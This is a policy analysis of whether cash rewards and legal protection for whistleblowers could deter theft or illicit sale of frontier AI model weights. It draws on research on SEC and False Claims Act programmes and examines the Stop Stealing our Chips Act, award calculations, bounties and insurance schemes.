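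Rewards also make accomplices afraid of one another. Suppose an accomplice gets $1 million for his part. If caught, he forfeits it and loses another $4 million. At a 10% chance of detection, he expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or $500,000, by staying silent. If he confesses in return for immunity alone and has to give up the $1 million, he is left with nothing, so he would confess only if he thought the risk of detection had risen above 20%, perhaps because he had stopped trusting a partner. But a reward of more than $500,000 makes confessing the better choice even if he trusts his partners completely. His partners can work this out too, and may decide not to involve him or not to start. They could offer him more money to stay quiet, but he could take it and report them anyway.

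### Awards, lawsuits, leniency and protection

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known government programme that pays for tips. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower who volunteers original information gets 10% to 30% of the money collected if the case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC normally pays the full 30% if it expects that to be $5 million or less. It can pay more to someone who also used the company's internal reporting system, and less to someone who delayed or took part in the offence.

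The agency decides whether to act on a tip, and it pays the whistleblower nothing if it collects nothing. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved SEC staff a lot of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money. Someone who reports a colleague for selling model weights could easily go unpaid too if the seller hid the proceeds.

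The False Claims Act of 1863, which Congress strengthened in 1986, lets anyone who learns that a company has cheated the federal government sue it on the government's behalf, in what lawyers call a *qui tam* suit. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, explains that the defendant may have to pay up to three times the value of the false claims. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the Justice Department joins the case. If it doesn't, the whistleblower can continue without it and receive 25% to 30%.

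A lawsuit costs money, and the whistleblower needs a lawyer who is willing to share the risk. In Leder-Luis's model, whistleblowers sue if *πsR* > *C*, where *π* is the chance of winning, *s* their share, *R* the recovery and *C* their costs, including the damage to their careers. With a 40% chance of winning a fifth of $5 million, a whistleblower expects $400,000. If suing would cost them $500,000, they won't sue, even if stopping the fraud would save the public far more. Small frauds therefore tend to go unreported. A sale of weights could go unreported for the same reason, even if it did much more harm, because the engineer who sold them is likely to have too little money to pay a large judgment, which would keep *R* small.

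Leniency lowers the penalty of an offender who confesses, as in the Justice Department's cartel programme, but it gives innocent colleagues no incentive to report. Protection against retaliation helps innocent employees, but it is meant only to restore what they lose by speaking up. An employee who wins back her job and lost pay after two years of litigation is still worse off than if she had kept quiet.

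### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, while the SEC found 6.6%, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (2010). In 82% of the cases in which the whistleblower's name was known, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

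The study also includes a rough test of rewards. The government pays a large share of American medical bills, so an employee who discovers fraud at a health-care company can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. In most other industries at the time, employees had little prospect of a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and only 14% elsewhere. Some of that gap may exist because many clerks and nurses see medical billing records, but the gap is large. Dyck and colleagues also found that the rewards did not increase frivolous lawsuits.

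Whistleblowers also seem to help after an investigation has begun. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) matched 934 employee complaints from 2002 to 2010 with cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought for misleading accounts. In cases with a whistleblower, companies and employees paid larger penalties, guilty executives got longer prison sentences, and regulators started proceedings sooner. An early draft counted 145 such cases and credited whistleblowers with more than $16 billion in extra penalties, according to JD Supra. The draft also found that these cases took ten months longer.

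These results provide little evidence about rewards, because the employees had complained of retaliation and few could have expected any payment. Employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have led to heavy penalties anyway. Every case in the study ended in enforcement, so it doesn't show how many tips were useless.

### How many tips are useful

In fiscal year 2025, the SEC paid about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers. It received about 27,000 tips that year, but about 12,000 came from two people, who had sent over 14,000 the year before. Excluding those two people's tips, the SEC paid roughly one person for every 300 tips it received. This is a crude measure, because awards are for tips from earlier years, and a good tip may lead to a penalty too small to qualify for an award. But most tips clearly earn nothing, and the SEC still has to read them.

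Whistleblower payments vary widely from year to year. The SEC paid $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024 (Sadoudi (2026), *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*). A single award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total. In fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller agency with a similar programme, paid more than $193 million (Phillips & Cohen (2026)). An employee deciding whether to risk her career by reporting a violation can't predict her own award from these totals.

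Future whistleblower awards depend on how much the SEC can collect from offenders. In fiscal year 2026, the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, of which only $343 million was civil penalties (SEC, 2026).

In the fiscal year 2023, the government won or settled a record 543 cases under the False Claims Act, worth $2.68 billion, and $2.3 billion of that came from cases that whistleblowers had started, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The law firm also reports that a newer Justice Department programme that pays for tips about corporate crime received more than 250 in its first few months, many of which seemed to reveal crimes the department did not know about.

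Critics worry that rewards encourage malicious or worthless accusations. Fewer than 36% of the health-care lawsuits that Leder-Luis counted recovered any money. However, he points out that whistleblowers drop some good cases because of the cost and some defendants settle weak ones to avoid the risk of a trial. Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that private lawsuits can separate good information from bad better than an agency that collects tips, partly because a lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds has little reason to take a baseless one.

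A reward that depends on a penalty also gives people no reason to invent an offence, unless they can fake the evidence. Someone who wants to hurt a rival can already file a false report without a reward. But false reports may still do harm by making investigators sceptical. In a laboratory experiment by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (2020), protection that was easy to obtain led to more true reports but also more false ones, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Requiring stronger evidence for protection reduced this problem. The experiment tested protection rather than payment, but an agency that pays for tips about stolen weights would face the same difficulty, because many engineers open a model's files as part of their jobs and a colleague may mistake this for theft.

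### Reporting outside the company, and reporting late

Companies have also objected that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government, before the company can fix the problem. This would be a serious drawback for model weights, because the developer can close an account or stop a transfer within minutes, while an agency might take days to read the tip.

The best direct evidence on whether rewards lead employees to bypass their managers comes from Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. They interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies, 22 of whom had worked for the company they sued. Of these 22, 18 had first tried to solve the problem internally, which doesn't suggest that the prospect of money had this effect. But the sample is small, and people who later sue may want to present themselves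 as loyal employees.

Investors did not seem to share the companies' concern either. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions*, compared share prices around 21 events in the creation of the SEC programme. American companies' shares did better than those of foreign companies that the rules did not cover. So investors apparently expected the average company to benefit, although they could have been wrong.

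In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who report to the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* suggests that this ruling helped increase the number of tips that year. An employee who told only her manager had less protection than one who told the government, so she had a reason to bypass her manager even without a reward.

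Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty can also tempt them to wait while the offence grows. The accounting researchers Scheetz and Wall presented office workers and managers with frauds above and below the threshold for an SEC award. Knowing about the award seemed to make them more inclined to delay reporting. Interviews suggested that many were confused about whether the threshold applied to the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions. In 2025, the SEC granted awards to 48 people and cut eight awards for unreasonable delay.

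Whistleblowers are less tempted to wait if the offence is a single sale, because the reward would grow little in the meantime. But waiting would do much more damage. If a Medicare whistleblower waits six months, the government loses six more months of money. Someone who learns that a colleague plans to sell a model, and reports it only after the sale, has lost the chance to prevent it.

### Medicare fraud

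Leder-Luis made the most ambitious estimate of how much fraud whistleblowers prevent. He studied four groups of lawsuits over claims to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and disabled people. To estimate what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued, he compared three of the groups with other kinds of care on which spending had risen in a similar way, shifting these in time where necessary and combining them to match the trend before the lawsuits. For the fourth, he used hospitals in states where nobody had sued over the same practice. He treated the gap between predicted and actual spending over the next five years, discounted at 10% a year, as fraud that the lawsuits had prevented.

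| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients for a spine procedure that needed no stay | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted other patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.2 billion |

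The total saving was $18.9 billion, about ten times the settlements. The government spent less than $108.5 million on all health-care whistleblower cases in 2018, so even a much smaller saving would easily justify the cost.

The actual saving may well be much smaller. The first group of lawsuits accounts for 92% of the total, and the others saved about $1.50 for each dollar of settlement. If spending would have stayed level without the lawsuits, the total saving falls to $5.6 billion, although another version of the calculation raises it to $27.6 billion. Medicare also rewrote the formula for the extra payments in 2003, soon after the first of these lawsuits. Some hospitals probably stopped manipulating the payments because the new formula prevented it, not because they feared a lawsuit. The Botox result has an innocent explanation, since regulators approved the drug for migraine two months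 after the settlement.

Leder-Luis chose large, successful cases and did not compare them with a world without rewards. The government might have discovered some of these frauds by itself. His estimate is therefore good evidence that exposing a large fraud saves money, but weaker evidence about how many additional frauds rewards expose.

The Medicare evidence also carries over poorly to weights because a single sale may leave nothing to stop, whereas hospitals bill Medicare every month, so a lawsuit can stop next month's fraud. Leder-Luis measures only this effect, which he calls specific deterrence. A reward for reporting a sale of weights would have to work through what he calls general deterrence, in which other people decide not to offend because they have seen someone exposed. He assumes that this effect exists but does not measure it.

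### Accounting fraud and tax evasion

Studies of company accounts come closer to measuring general deterrence. The Dodd-Frank reward applied to nearly all listed American companies at about the same time, soon after the financial crisis, so it is hard to find companies to compare them with. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies whose managers already had to worry about paid whistleblowers before 2011 with companies whose managers did not. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false-claims laws that covered financial fraud. If one of these states' pension funds owned shares in a company, an employee who exposed false accounts there could claim a reward from the state.

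Berger and Lee compared the two groups using the reports of more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. Since most fraud stays hidden, they used the F-score, which estimates the probability that a company's accounts are false from signs such as profits that far exceed the cash coming in. After the federal reward took effect, this probability fell by 12% to 22% among the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. They also found that exposure to a state law reduced it by 11.5%, and by more where the law offered whistleblowers more money. They found no significant effect on audit fees, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. Lee had earlier estimated the effect of the state laws at 7%, using a longer period.

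The main weakness of this evidence is the F-score, which a manager could lower by becoming more cautious about legitimate accounting choices or by cheating in ways the formula doesn't detect. The Dodd-Frank Act also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the rewards may not explain the whole effect. But more generous state laws had a larger effect, which suggests that money matters.

Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found that American companies became significantly less likely to produce fraudulent accounts after the programme began, after allowing for other regulation. This supports Berger and Lee's conclusion, but the two studies are not fully independent evidence because they concern the same law and the same few years.

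Eli Amir, Adi Lazar and Shai Levi (2018) studied a 2013 campaign by the Israeli Tax Authority that encouraged the public to report tax evaders. They found that tax collections rose afterwards and attributed the rise to deterrence. The campaign may also have reminded people of the risk of an audit, so the study is better evidence for publicity than for paying informers. An AI company could run similar publicity at almost no cost.

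An effect of the size that Berger and Lee found would be useful but modest for weights, since five in six illicit sales would still take place. However, their explanation for the fall in fraud is encouraging in the case of companies. They suggest that even honest managers tighten internal controls when they worry that an employee may report a problem first. A developer with the same worry might check more carefully who controls a foreign partner before giving it a copy of a model.

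### Money and the sense of duty

Some people report wrongdoing because they think reporting it is right, and payment might weaken that motive. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) tested this in *The Incentives Matrix* with survey experiments on more than 2,000 employees. Participants read about illegal conduct at a company and said whether they would report it. The law they read about varied. It might offer a reward, protect whistleblowers, impose a duty to report, or punish silence.

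In some cases, offering money led to less reporting. A reward was unnecessary and could be counterproductive when people found the conduct seriously wrong, but they needed one when it did not trouble them much. Most engineers would probably regard a colleague's secret sale of a dangerous model as seriously wrong, so a clear duty to report and good protection for whistleblowers might be enough. Money might matter more for a licence to a foreign joint venture with unclear owners, which looks more like a paperwork problem.

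Survey participants don't risk their careers, though, and may like to think that money wouldn't sway them. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment, using real money, in which an employee could report a manager whose lawbreaking benefited the firm and harmed the public. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken people's other motives. The prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting if the public understood the harm and discouraged it if the public did not. By that logic, an engineer is more likely to report a sale if her colleagues and the public understand why losing control of a model is dangerous.

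The stakes in the laboratory were small and the consequences lasted an hour, whereas the median health-care whistleblower lawsuit in Leder-Luis's data took 2.6 years. The median successful lawsuit paid the whistleblower $250,000, less than many AI engineers earn in a year. Bankhead (2010) reports that many of the people Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed felt the money did not match what they had sacrificed. For well-paid employees, the danger that a reward is too small to make up for a lost career may therefore be greater than the danger that it crowds out their sense of duty.

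### Paying accomplices

Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested whether rewards break up groups of offenders. Participants in Stockholm and Rome played rival sellers who could agree to fix prices. When the experimenters introduced fines, participants formed fewer cartels, but the remaining cartels charged more. Leniency for those who confessed reduced the number of cartels further, but made the surviving ones more stable. When the experimenters paid participants to report cartels, they did so systematically and prices finally fell. This fits the idea that leniency depends on accomplices distrusting one another, while rewards work without that distrust.

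The Justice Department now pays whistleblowers in cartel cases too, under a programme it launched in 2025 (Constantine Cannon's *Government Enforcement Actions* (2026)). The programme is too new to show whether real cartels respond as the students did.

If offenders can be paid for reporting, someone could help arrange an offence in order to report it, or take part knowing that he can claim a reward later. The SEC reduces awards for this reason, and did so in four cases in 2025. But an accomplice who expects a small award may not report at all, and in a secret sale the accomplices may be the only ones with proof. For sales of weights, it makes sense to reduce the award more for an engineer who started the scheme than for a broker or technician he recruited, because the scheme would not exist without the engineer.

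### Who would know about a sale

An employee who copies the files alone and deals directly with one buyer has no accomplice in the company who could report them. *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) describes a similar difficulty with insider trading, which often involves only one person and may leave no paper trail for a colleague to find. Accounting fraud, by contrast, requires falsifying documents that others will see. A lone employee's sale of weights resembles insider trading more than accounting or Medicare fraud, so the effects found in studies of those two frauds would probably be smaller here.

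The people most likely to know about such a sale work for the buyer. The buyer needs engineers to install and run the stolen model, and some of them will wonder where it came from. If the buyer is a private company in a country whose residents can safely contact American authorities, any of these engineers could claim a reward, even years after the sale. The risk of being reported could deter both buyer and seller. Unlike access monitoring, rewards do not depend on the owner noticing that someone has copied the files.

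A company that unlawfully sells its own weights has to involve more people than an employee who steals them alone. It needs people to negotiate and review the contract, send the files and record the payment, and each of them can keep copies of emails about the sale. Rewards are therefore more promising against these sales than against theft by a single employee.

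## How a reward for reporting weight transfers could be built

No American law offers a reward specifically for reporting the sale of model weights. The closest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would pay people who report breaches of export controls. Its sponsors mainly had smuggled chips in mind, but the text covers any violation of the Export Control Reform Act, including exporting weights without a required licence. Under the bill, an informant could earn tens of millions of dollars for exposing a solvent company that sold a model at a stated price, but very little for exposing an employee who stole one.

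### What the Senate passed

The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026. People of any nationality can qualify for a reward, which is useful because the engineers who install a stolen model may well work for a foreign buyer. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties, and individuals whom the government has sanctioned, barred from exporting or put on the Entity List. An engineer at a company on the Entity List could apparently still claim a reward if he isn't on the list himself.

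The informant has to volunteer information that the Commerce Department doesn't already have and that comes from their own knowledge or analysis, so an outside researcher who recognised a stolen model from its answers could qualify. IAPS calculates that whoever discovered TSMC's chips in Huawei's products could have earned a $300 million reward if TSMC had paid the $1 billion fine it reportedly faced.

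If the information leads to a fine under the export-control statute, the Commerce Secretary may pay the informant between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The bill that senators introduced in 2025 rewarded only information that led to penalties above $1 million, but the version they passed has no such threshold. The word "may" is a weakness, because the Secretary could refuse to pay someone who has already given up a career. The SEC, by contrast, has to pay a whistleblower who meets its conditions.

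Compliance staff and internal auditors, who are among the people most likely to notice a disguised sale, generally can't claim a reward for reporting what they learn at work. They can if they reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to prevent significant financial harm or that the company is obstructing an investigation, or if they told the company at least 120 days earlier. These exceptions suit accounting fraud better than weight sales. A company that sells its own model may greatly harm the public without harming its own finances, and the buyer could have used the model for months before the 120 days were up.

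An informant can report anonymously, for instance through a lawyer, but may have to give his name to collect the award. Commerce must keep his identity confidential unless it has to reveal it to a defendant in a public proceeding. If only three people knew about the sale, though, the others could guess who reported it. An employer may not dismiss, demote or harass him for reporting, and a court can order the company to take him back and pay him double his lost wages with interest, but an American court order would be of little use to an engineer working for the buyer in another country.

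Fines that result from tips would go into a new fund, which would pay the awards and the cost of handling reports. Commerce could spend the rest on enforcement, and any money left at the end of the year would go to the Treasury. IAPS worries that letting Commerce spend the money on enforcement gives BIS a reason to pursue unjust penalties, so it would limit the fund to awards and the programme's own costs.

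The bill gives Commerce 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. The informant would then receive updates on the case at least every 90 days, although the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) gives the interval as 30 days. Sixty days may be reasonable for a shipment of servers that has already left, but it is far too long when an engineer thinks a colleague will send a model abroad within days.

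### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version of the bill 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate's bill reached the House the following month and has stayed "at the desk", meaning the House has neither voted on it nor sent it to a committee. wtfvote.us lists no later action.

In June, the sponsor of the House version tried to attach it to the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026) kept the $1 million threshold but provided that the Secretary "shall" pay. It would also bar employers from obstructing reports to Commerce, protect employees who have complained only to their managers, and keep at least $100 million in the fund from year to year.

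The House Rules Committee apparently did not allow Kean's amendment to reach the floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* instead credits him with an amendment on counter-drone research. In the Senate, three other chip bills took priority, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, July 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 4 December 2026) reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to include those three in the final defence bill. The whistleblower bill is not among them. Congress could still pass it separately, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

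### What an informant would receive

Suppose a developer sells its weights for $100 million to a buyer who needs a licence and doesn't have one. The maximum civil penalty is twice the price, or $200 million, so an informant could receive $20 million to $60 million. BIS often settles for less. If it accepted 27% of the sale price, as it did from Seagate, the award would be between $2.7 million and $8.1 million. If the seller were a failing start-up that had spent the proceeds and had $5 million left, the award would be at most $1.5 million.

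Suppose an employee steals the weights, sells them abroad for $10 million and hides the money where no court can reach it. He has $500,000 in other assets. BIS could fine him $20 million but collect only the $500,000, so the informant would get only $50,000 to $150,000. Even if the government later recovered the $10 million, the award might not rise, because the Senate's text bases awards on fines, although it lists forfeited property among the results the programme should reward. If Congress counted forfeited money as well, the informant could receive another $1 million to $3 million, unless a court gave the recovered money to the model's owner as compensation.

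If a court imposes only a small fine, the award is small too. Thirty per cent of Linwei Ding's fine would have been $7,500 at most. An informant would have received nothing, because the fine was for trade-secret theft, not an export offence. Kean's $1 million threshold would also have ruled out any payment.

In the third case, a developer licenses its model to a foreign joint venture for a nominal $1 million and receives $300 million worth of computing power in return under a separate contract. If BIS values the deal by the licence fee alone, the maximum penalty is $2 million. If it counts the computing power as part of the price, the maximum is about $600 million. If it can't value the deal, the maximum is about $300,000 per violation.

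| Transfer | Amount collected | Award at 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells for $100 million and pays the maximum penalty | $200 million | $20 million to $60 million |
| Same sale, but the company has $5 million left | $5 million | $500,000 to $1.5 million |
| Employee sells for $10 million and has $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 to $150,000 |
| Licence valued at its $1 million fee | $2 million | $200,000 to $600,000 |
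| Licence valued with the computing power | About $600 million | About $60 million to $180 million |
| Licence with no provable value, one violation | About $300,000 | $30,000 to $90,000 |

An employee who knew everything about the joint venture couldn't predict whether the award for reporting it would be enough to buy a car or enough to make her rich. BIS could reduce this uncertainty by setting a minimum value for weights, based on the computing power used to train them. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips, assuming each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, which would allow a penalty of $280 million and an award of at least $28 million. This method leaves out the costs of data, salaries and failed experiments, but it would let employees estimate the minimum award before deciding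 whether to report.

### The existing American routes

A whistleblower would get no export reward if the transfer didn't break export law, and an engineer who sells a stolen model to a rival in the same city may not have exported anything. Kean's amendment would let the Secretary pay rewards for related cases that other agencies bring, which might include a prosecution for trade-secret theft, but only if the export case also succeeded.

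The existing programmes leave much the same gap. The table compares them with the Senate's bill and a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

| Route | Does it pay? | Does it protect? | Does it cover weight theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act (not yet law) | Yes, at the Secretary's discretion | Yes | Only if the transfer breaks export law |
| Justice Department corporate awards | Yes, at the department's discretion | Not directly | Not as such |
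| Treasury programme | Yes | Yes | Only with money laundering or a sanctions violation |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, for some safety staff | Only in some circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | No | Yes | Yes, if a security failure could allow it |

The Justice Department started its corporate whistleblower programme as a three-year pilot in August 2024. If offenders forfeit more than $1 million after victims are compensated, the programme can pay a whistleblower up to 30% of the first $100 million. A share of forfeited money suits a sale of weights better than a share of fines, because nearly the whole price is profit and a court can order the seller to give it up. The programme covers only certain corporate crimes, though. In May 2025 the department added sanctions offences and customs fraud, but not trade-secret theft. No law specific to the programme protects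 whistleblowers from retaliation, although prosecutors can treat a company less leniently for punishing one.

The Treasury's programme pays for information about money laundering and sanctions violations. BIS has encouraged people who know of export offences to use it, according to IAPS, but a reward requires action by the Treasury or the Justice Department, so a penalty from BIS alone doesn't qualify. Selling weights to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought Peter Williams's stolen hacking tools, would now violate sanctions, so the seller's colleague might be paid for reporting it. Reporting a sale to an unsanctioned company, paid for by ordinary bank transfer, probably wouldn't qualify.

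California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself, to state or federal authorities or to a manager. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights, so an employee could report that her company had broken its own security commitments. The law covers reports of a colleague's theft less clearly, because it counts stolen weights as a safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects an employee who tells the police or a manager about a suspected breach of any state or federal statute.

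The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is the best fit for model weights. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security failure that could let someone steal advanced AI, even if no one has exploited it yet, but it wouldn't pay them a reward.

A whistleblower may have to reveal some of the company's secrets to explain what happened. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. Few engineers are likely to know this, so developers could explain it in staff training.

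### What an informant stands to lose

An employee who reports her own company risks her equity as well as her salary. Suppose she has $10 million in unvested equity and thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will find a way to dismiss her. Her expected loss is then $5 million. If she also owns $3 million of vested shares and the company is worth $1 billion, a $200 million fine would reduce the value of those shares by about $600,000, which is in effect her share of the fine.

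If she exposes the $100 million sale and it draws the maximum penalty, her award would be at least $20 million. At a discount rate of 10%, $20 million paid five years later is worth $12.4 million to her today. With a 40% chance that the case succeeds, she can expect about $5 million, slightly less than she stands to lose. An award of 30% would more than cover her loss, but she can't know in advance that she will get it. Grunewald also thinks that insiders are unlikely to risk their careers if they might wait a decade for the money, and the Cadence case took nearly that long.

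The Senate's bill would give a dismissed employee double back pay, but it doesn't mention shares, so she might have to argue in court that hers count as pay. Congress could require companies to let a whistleblower's shares keep vesting until her case ends. This might encourage more reports from highly paid staff than a larger award would, and it would cost honest companies almost nothing.

Someone who reports a colleague for stealing the company's weights is in a much better position. The company is the victim and has good reason to be grateful, unless the report exposes poor security that managers would prefer to hide. A reward of a few hundred thousand dollars might be enough in that case. The Act's formula offers the smallest awards for theft, where informants also tend to have the least to lose.

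### Fixed and preventive bounties

A government could instead promise a fixed sum, say $5 million, for information that proves an illicit transfer of frontier weights. The reward would then not depend on the thief's assets or on whether the offence came under export or trade-secret law. The cost would be small if such transfers are rare. The $100 million that Kean wants to keep in the fund would pay for 20 bounties, and that money would come from other offenders' fines.

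Some governments already pay for tips without linking the amount to a fine. South Korea's industrial-technology law lets the state reward people who report leaks, within its budget. China's Ministry of State Security issued rules in 2022 that offer more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for the most valuable reports of threats to national security. Reporting a secret sale of a frontier model to a foreign intelligence service would probably qualify, but reporting an ordinary commercial leak might not. The US State Department offers up to $10 million for information about people who attack critical infrastructure on a foreign government's behalf. These programmes show that fixed rewards are practical, but they don't show that such rewards would work for model weights.

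Someone would have to decide when the evidence was strong enough to pay the reward. A conviction could take years, as it did in Ding's case, but paying on suspicion alone could reward a false accusation. One compromise would be to pay half once investigators confirmed that someone had transferred a copy of the weights without permission, and the rest after a conviction or settlement.

Even a quickly paid reward can't prevent a transfer that has already happened. The Senate's bill would accept reports of goods that someone is "about to" export, and fines for attempts count towards an award. But an early enough report may stop a sale before anyone has committed an offence. There would then be no fine and no award, so the informant would earn more by waiting until a colleague had sent the files.

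A preventive bounty would reverse that incentive by paying most for information that stops a transfer. It could halve once a copy of the weights has left, then keep falling with each month the report is delayed. If a sale would do $1 billion of harm, a $5 million bounty would cover its cost if one in 200 paid reports prevented a sale, not counting the cost of investigating the reports.

Proving that a sale would have gone ahead is difficult. Investigators could look for a negotiated price, a payment or an agreed delivery, and could let the deal proceed with worthless files in place of the weights. The US Attorney General can already pay a similar reward for information that prevents espionage, but the law defines espionage by reference to national-defence and classified information, and doesn't cover economic espionage. Extending it to weights would take a fairly simple amendment, and the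 FBI already handles such cases. The reward would also need a reporting line that someone answers at night.

### Reporting an offer

The first person who could report a planned sale is often the employee the buyer approaches. Listening to an offer isn't a crime, but he may have accepted a deposit or copied some files before he changed his mind. He could then be charged with attempt or conspiracy, which gives him good reason to stay silent. Prosecutors can grant immunity in individual cases, but a published immunity rule would be more useful because he has to decide whether to report the sale before he knows how they will treat him.

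The immunity could cover everything an employee did before giving anyone a copy of the weights, if he surrendered the files and any payment. Like any lighter penalty for coming forward, it would make employees somewhat less afraid to take the first steps toward a sale. Ending the immunity at delivery limits that problem, because until then the harm can still be prevented.

A modest reward won't persuade someone who cares only about money. With a 20% chance of detection and a ten-year sentence if caught, the illustrative employee with a $10 million offer still expects to gain $2.4 million by selling, which is more than the $1 million he would receive for reporting the buyer. The reward would mainly influence people who would refuse anyway but might not tell anyone.

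Those reports could make recruiting an insider much riskier. Suppose a buyer expects to approach three employees before one agrees, and each has a 20% chance of reporting him. He then has a 51% chance of going unreported across all three approaches. If a reward and a simple reporting procedure raise each employee's chance of reporting him to 60%, his chance of going unreported falls to 6%. Even a foreign agency that doesn't fear fines may not want to risk losing an intelligence officer or a network of contacts.

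### Rewards from employers and insurers

Without waiting for Congress, an AI company could reward its staff for reporting stolen weights, suspicious offers and serious security failures, whether or not export law applied. It could pay quickly, perhaps in shares, and guarantee that nobody would lose unvested equity for an honest report. Chip companies already have anonymous channels for reporting diverted chips, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but IAPS says these offer much weaker incentives than the SEC's awards. IAPS also reports that three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal year 2021 had tried an internal channel first, so a company that rewarded internal reports would probably hear of many problems before the government did.

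A company won't pay employees to expose its own unlawful sale of model weights. If the weights are stolen, it might pay an informant and then settle quietly with the thief. Developers could avoid both problems by putting money into a common fund with an independent trustee, who would decide on claims and pass every credible report to the authorities. If six developers each contributed $5 million, the fund would cover several large rewards.

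The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical system, which he calls fine-insured bounties. Each offence would carry a large fine, and part of it would go to whoever proved the offence. Everyone would have to carry insurance that covered the fines, so they would be paid even if the offender was poor. Insurers would charge risky clients more, and could demand monitoring or agree with clients in advance on other punishments.

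Suppose 100 employees have access to a model, and selling it carries a $50 million fine. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of selling it each year, and half of all sellers are caught, the insurer expects to pay $2,500 a year per employee. Covering all 100 would cost about $250,000 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. An informant who received a fifth of the fine would get $10 million, compared with at most $150,000 from the thief in the earlier example. These probabilities are guesses, and an insurer would have almost no past cases on which to base a premium.

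Insurance ensures that the reward is paid, but it means the thief doesn't bear the fine. Deterring him would still require the threat of prison, or a contract that let the insurer seize his shares. California law bars insurers from covering losses that a client causes wilfully, so the system would need new legislation. An insurer gains by preventing a sale but saves $50 million if a completed sale never comes to light, so it shouldn't control the evidence.

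A less ambitious version would require companies to post a bond before they received a copy of another developer's weights or exported their own. If a start-up had posted $50 million, for example, that money could pay a fine and a whistleblower's award even if the company went bankrupt. The requirement would make legitimate partnerships more expensive, particularly for small companies.

Grunewald suggests another option, which is to let individuals sue export violators and keep part of the penalty, as they can under the False Claims Act. But a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that such suits under the Act were unconstitutional, and the government supported an appeal.

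### Invented and provoked offences

A reward large enough to persuade an engineer to report a crime could also encourage false reports. The Senate's bill requires anyone who seeks an award to submit information under penalty of perjury, and lets Commerce stop accepting reports from people who repeatedly submit ones that aren't credible. These are reasonable safeguards against careless accusations, but they would do less to stop an engineer who maintains the access logs from altering them to incriminate a colleague. A company that offers rewards therefore needs a second record that the engineer can't edit.

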